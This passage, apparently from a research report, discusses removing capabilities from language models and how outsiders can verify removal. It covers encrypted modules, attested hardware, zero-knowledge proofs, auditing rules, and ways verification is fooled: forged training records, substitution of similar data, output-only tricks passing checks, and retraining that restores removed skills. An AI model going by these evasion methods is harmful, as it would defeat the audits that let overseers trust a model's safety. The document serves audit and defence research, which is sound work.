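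Certain networks keep running averages of the data they process. The developer has to freeze these averages, because they can carry information into the core even when the masks block every gradient. The method also can't remove a person whom the core has already learned about. The experiments concern privacy in image search, so they don't measure how hard it would be to restore a dangerous skill in a language model.

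The same arrangement would suit GRAM. If the module were stored separately, everyone could safely know exactly where it attaches to the model, because someone with only the core would be in the same position as if the module had been deleted. The developer would have to keep the module file secret for years, and couldn't take it back if someone stole it.

Trusted users also need a way to use the module. If the developer runs it on its own servers, the developer keeps control over access, but users depend on the connection and have to send the developer their data. They could also train their own model on the module's answers. If the developer sends out the file instead, it can leak from any recipient.

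### Encrypted modules and protected hardware

A developer could instead leave the module in the public file but encrypt it. The location can then be public, as with the digital lockers described earlier. Encryption itself adds little delay, because a computer can decrypt even a large module quickly.

The module is harder to protect while it is in use. An ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run them, so every user with the key can also copy the decrypted module. Speith and colleagues showed the same weakness in chip design software. All downloaded copies open with the same key, so one careless or dishonest user can expose the module in every copy. Giving each user a separate key would help the developer find out who leaked the module, but it wouldn't make the module secret again. If someone later breaks the cipher, the developer also can't re-encrypt files that others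 have already downloaded.

Some forms of encryption let a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but they are still far too slow for everyday use with large language models. The results are also encrypted, so the user has to ask the key holder to decrypt each answer. It is usually simpler for the key holder to run the module instead. In theory, obfuscation would let the user get answers without asking the key holder, but the provably secure methods are even less practical.

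Protected hardware is meant to stop the computer's owner from reading the decrypted module, which exists only inside a special area of the processor. Before the developer's server sends the decryption key, the chip sends the server a signed statement of which software it is running. The defense relies on the secrecy of the keys inside the chip, so the developer can publish the module's location and the design of the whole system.

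This restricts the module to certain chips and usually requires a server that checks them and issues keys. Encryption and checking add some delay. Users also can't inspect or adapt the module freely, so that part of the model is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

Such hardware has failed before. In 2018, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues used an attack called Foreshadow to read data from the protected area of Intel processors. They also extracted keys that the chips used to prove what software they were running, so an attacker could have faked that proof. Intel issued updates, and a server can refuse to give new keys to chips without them, but an update doesn't help once someone has copied the module.

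Attackers who own the machine can also open it and connect measuring equipment. Chip makers often exclude such physical attacks, or the more sophisticated ones, from the protection they promise. Protected hardware is therefore safer in a data center the developer trusts than in an attacker's possession, and a developer who ships a module to unknown users has to plan for physical attacks.

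## Can outsiders verify a removal without publishing the location?

A developer who keeps a capability's location secret may still want outsiders to believe that the capability is gone. Suppose a company announces that it has removed a model's ability to use Lisp by erasing a module. The announcement contains three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence an outsider needs | How much the location helps |
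|---|---|---|
| Erasure: the module's weights are gone | The model before and after, and a test showing that the module held Lisp | A great deal |
| Absence: the remaining weights can't produce Lisp | Strong attempts to get Lisp out of the finished model | A little |
| Cost: restoring Lisp takes at least a stated effort | Retraining attacks with stated data and budgets | Only for testing an attacker who knows it |

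An auditor who knows the location can use a short program to confirm that every weight there is zero. But zeros alone prove little, because a developer could point to weights that never did anything. The auditor also needs the complete model, to check that it loses its Lisp ability when the module is off and that the other weights are the same in both versions.

A developer can correctly report that it deleted part of a model but be wrong that the capability is gone. In one test by Jin and colleagues, an auditor with a list of the deleted experts would have confirmed that they had been removed, but most of the biology knowledge was still in the model.

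It is harder to show that a capability is absent, because one failed attempt to find it doesn't rule out that another would succeed. Claims about how much effort it takes to restore a capability also depend on the attack used. Casper and colleagues report that developers of unlearning and similar defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining examples. When other researchers attacked such defenses, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own recovery test.

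The developer of an open-weight model can keep the location secret only if the released file doesn't reveal it. A block of zeros reveals the location, but removing the units from the file entirely, as GRAM allows, may not. In LACUNA, one simple classifier could not find the scattered mask.

### Why auditors ask for the weights

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send prompts to a model will miss too much. They can't tell whether the model lacks Lisp ability or a separate filter blocks it. A developer who knows the test questions can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying problem.

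Auditors with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that bring out a capability, inspect the model's internal activity, and retrain the model to look for dormant capabilities. In Che and colleagues' tests, tampering with the model usually brought back far more of the suppressed knowledge than attacks that changed only the input did.

Google took the opposite view when it lobbied on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it shows how the actual system behaves and is less risky than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. The risk argument is weak for an open-weight model, since everyone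 will soon have the weights.

The material that the developer doesn't release remains sensitive. Casper and colleagues (2024) recommend that auditors also see training code, data and internal test results. If the developer has tried to fix a problem, auditors may need the weights from before and after the fix. For a removed capability, leaking the earlier weights would do far more damage than leaking the location, because those weights still contain the capability.

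The same paper suggests ways to limit leaks. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that doesn't reveal the weights, perhaps after developing the tests on a mock model. But someone may be able to reconstruct the weights from certain results the interface returns, such as weights multiplied by internal activity. Auditors could also work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities, or under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors.

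### What the final weights can't show

Auditors can't confirm from the weights alone that a model never learned from certain material. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is because different training examples can produce the same weights. Each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples. If a batch has two examples whose gradients for some weight are 2 and 4, it changes that weight in the same way as a batch with gradients of 1 and 5, because the averages are equal.

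A dishonest developer could replace every batch that contains forbidden material in the record of a training run with a harmless one that has nearly the same average, then present the result as the record of a clean run. The model would not change. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a claim about the procedure the developer followed, so auditors have to check the procedure.

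One way to do that is to have the developer log the weights and data at each step. The auditor repeats a step and accepts it if

‖w_t − g(w_(t−1), d_t)‖ ≤ ε,

where w_t stands for the logged weights after step t, g is the training update, d_t is the batch, and ε allows for small differences between computers. The auditor also checks that no batch contains forbidden data.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a way to pass both checks even when ε is zero, which they describe in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. The developer does retrain the model, but replaces each forbidden example with the most similar permitted one. The model can then learn much of what it would have learned from the forbidden examples.

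Other researchers think the original forging threat was overstated. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forging methods left errors much larger than the normal differences between computers, often by several orders of magnitude, so auditors could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless someone has engineered the data. But neither result rules out Zhang and colleagues' method, which leaves no such error because the developer actually does the retraining.

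Tests of a model's answers are easy to fool. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built an attack that changes only the model's responses, not its internal state. It passed output-based checks about 97 percent of the time. Their own check, which compares internal activity in the original and the unlearned model, rejected more than 99 percent of these deceptive submissions.

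A change in internal activity doesn't prove removal, though. RMU changes that activity by design, and a little retraining can still undo much of its effect.

These verification studies all concern training data. But whether a model can write Lisp, and how much work it takes to restore that ability, depends on the weights and not on how the developer arrived at them. Auditors can therefore test the final weights to see whether the ability is absent and how hard it is to restore, without trusting any claim about how the model was trained.

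A model's training history matters when a developer uses it as evidence, such as by saying that the model can't write Lisp because nobody trained it on any. It also matters when the developer may have hidden a capability on purpose, since a behavior can be hidden so that no efficient test of the finished model detects it.

### Five ways to give access

No published audit appears to have used any of the methods below to check where a removed capability was located in a language model, so every row describes a proposed use.

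| Method | What it establishes | What can leak | Related use on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can inspect the named weights | The location | Research models with published designs |
| Confidential disclosure | The auditor's opinion | Anything the auditor saw | Reviews of internal safety documents |
| Commitment opened to the auditor | The developer didn't change the model or the stated location later | Anything the auditor saw | Commitments to weights |
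| Zero-knowledge proof | A statement about committed data is true | The statement itself | Proofs of replies from a model with 400 billion weights |
| Attested hardware | A known program produced this result from this model | The result, or more if the hardware fails | Benchmarks on a model with 8 billion weights |

Full publication costs almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to trust an auditor, but it gives attackers the whole saving S. Confidential disclosure mainly takes staff time, and METR's review of Anthropic's internal documents shows that developers will sometimes accept it. The public then has to trust the auditor. An auditor who works for several developers would also know several locations, so one leak could expose them all.

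#### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of the location,

c = H(location, r),

where H is a one-way function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint, and r is a long random number. The developer later gives the location and r to the auditor, who recalculates c. This prevents the developer from naming a different location after seeing the auditor's tests. The random number stops attackers from fingerprinting every likely location and looking for a match. Without it, they would need at most 16 tries for a design with four modules that are each on or off.

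Developers can commit to weights in a similar way. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reduces all the weights of an open model to a single fingerprint that anyone can recalculate from the downloaded file. It uses a Merkle tree, which fingerprints small blocks of data, then pairs of fingerprints, and so on until one is left.

To reveal one block, the developer supplies that block and one other fingerprint from each level of the tree. A model with 32 billion weights, split into blocks of 1,024, would have about 31 million blocks and a simple tree of 25 levels. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, each block would need 800 bytes of supporting data. A developer could use such a tree to show an auditor the erased blocks of a closed model without handing over the rest. The auditor would need much more to check whether the capability is absent or how hard it would be to restore.

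#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement about secret data is true without learning anything else about the data. Developers can now use such proofs to show that a committed model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve, and tests it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

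Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports FlashProve's speed and proof size. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs is 72 to 94 times slower per GPU than running the model normally.

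Sable is meant for open-weight models. On a model with 32 billion weights, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proving the results of a 1,000-question test with requests of that length would cost about $64. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

Both systems convert the model to a version that calculates with whole numbers. In Sable's main test, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at only 86.3 percent of positions. Song (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026) objects that this isn't the model a company runs, and proposes proofs for random samples of the normal calculation instead.

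With Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half of the compute without breaking the rules. Those settings are strict enough to catch a company that answers with a cheaper model, but they may miss a small hidden module, since the biology weights in the Wikipedia experiment made up only about 2 percent of each block.

A proof that a model failed a Lisp test would be evidence of absence, but only as good as the test. To prove erasure, a developer could commit to a mask m, with mᵢ = 1 for each erased weight and 0 for every other weight. The checker then picks random numbers rᵢ, and the developer proves that

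r₁m₁w₁ + r₂m₂w₂ + … + r_n m_n w_n = 0.

If any supposedly erased weight is not zero, the sum has only a negligible chance of being zero in the large number systems these proofs use. The developer would also have to prove that the mask has the stated size and that the original model could write Lisp only with those weights in place. Otherwise the mask could cover weights that were always unused.

This use is untested. Song opens hidden parts of a weight commitment inside a proof. That operation is related, but Song uses it to check calculations rather than erased weights.

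Proofs about training take longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights for the commitment, and 16 to 131 seconds of proving for 512 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The Wikipedia experiment used 3.7 billion training tokens. Even at 16 seconds each, proving every 512-token piece in turn would take more than three years, so a developer could realistically prove only a sample.

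*zkUnlearner* (2025) describes proofs that a developer retrained a model without certain data, and adds protection against forging. Without such protection, a developer could use the substitution trick of Zhang and colleagues and still produce a valid proof of retraining, because the developer would have carried out every step.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) also points out that a company could prove it unlearned something and then continue to serve the old model. Proofs that individual replies came from the new model can help prevent this. If the model is downloadable, users only have to compare their copy's fingerprint with that of the model in the proof.

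*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method that checks only parts of a calculation. The system commits to a model's internal activity in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals a few of the values. An older proof system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion weights. The faster method relies on an assumption about how well internal activity distinguishes models, and the checker sees some of that activity.

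#### Audits inside attested hardware

Protected hardware can run both a model and an audit of it. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer sent encrypted weights to a protected area of a cloud server, and the auditor sent encrypted test questions and code to the same area. The server ran the test and published one overall result, with a signed statement of which model, code and questions had produced it. This kept the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer.

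Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The protected server had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU server. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expect that a production version on GPUs with the same protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

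An audit of this kind could cover all three claims, though nobody appears to have tried one. The developer would load the location and both versions of the model, and the auditor would load the tests and retraining data. The server would then report only whether the weights were gone, how the model scored, and how much retraining restored the capability.

Retraining would be the slowest part, since a thorough attack like O'Brien and colleagues' takes many hours even on unprotected GPUs. Everyone would also have to trust the hardware vendor. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would make a false result less likely but give thieves more chances to steal the weights.

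### What current rules require

None of the main rules for frontier AI developers appears to require them to disclose where a capability is located in a model. The rules cover how developers assess and reduce risks, and they differ in how much outsiders can check.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to report their safety measures to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, to arrange independent evaluations. They also agree to use safeguards that are robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, so it matters how hard a removed capability is to restore. When they publish summaries of their reports, they may leave out details whose disclosure would weaken a safeguard.

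California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework. California also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and lets developers redact information for security reasons. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither state requires independent audits.

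Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law and has suitable internal controls. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may restrict auditors' note-taking, copying and removal of material.

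If a developer's framework relied on deleting a module, the module's location could count as material that an audit needs. But auditors could confirm that the developer had followed its framework without testing whether the rest of the model still had the capability.

The law helps public bodies less. DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted audit report, although developers must keep it for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward.

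### Would a secret location weaken public scrutiny?

If the location is secret, fewer people can look for mistakes, and a few auditors may miss a weakness that a larger group would find. Illinois law lets developers pay their auditors, but it forbids payment that depends on the result and any other financial ties between them. Even so, the public can't see what the auditor saw.

Developers can answer part of this objection by publishing recovery tests. The retraining attacks in earlier sections mostly didn't use the location, so a report can state the attacks, budget, kind of data and scores without revealing it. Casper and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of open-weight risk needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can repeat such tests or try stronger ones, but users of a closed model have to rely on an auditor or an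 attested result.

Some test material is itself dangerous, which is why O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out. A developer could use the same removal method on a harmless skill, such as Lisp programming, and publish that recovery test in full. The evidence would be indirect, because a method that works on Lisp may fail on virology.

Ordinary recovery tests also don't include an attacker who knows the location. An auditor with confidential access could run the same test with and without the location, and publish how much effort recovery took each time. No published audit appears to have done this. If the effort were nearly the same, the developer would have little reason to keep the location secret. If recovery took much less effort with the location, the public would learn that the removal depended on a secret that someone could discover or leak.
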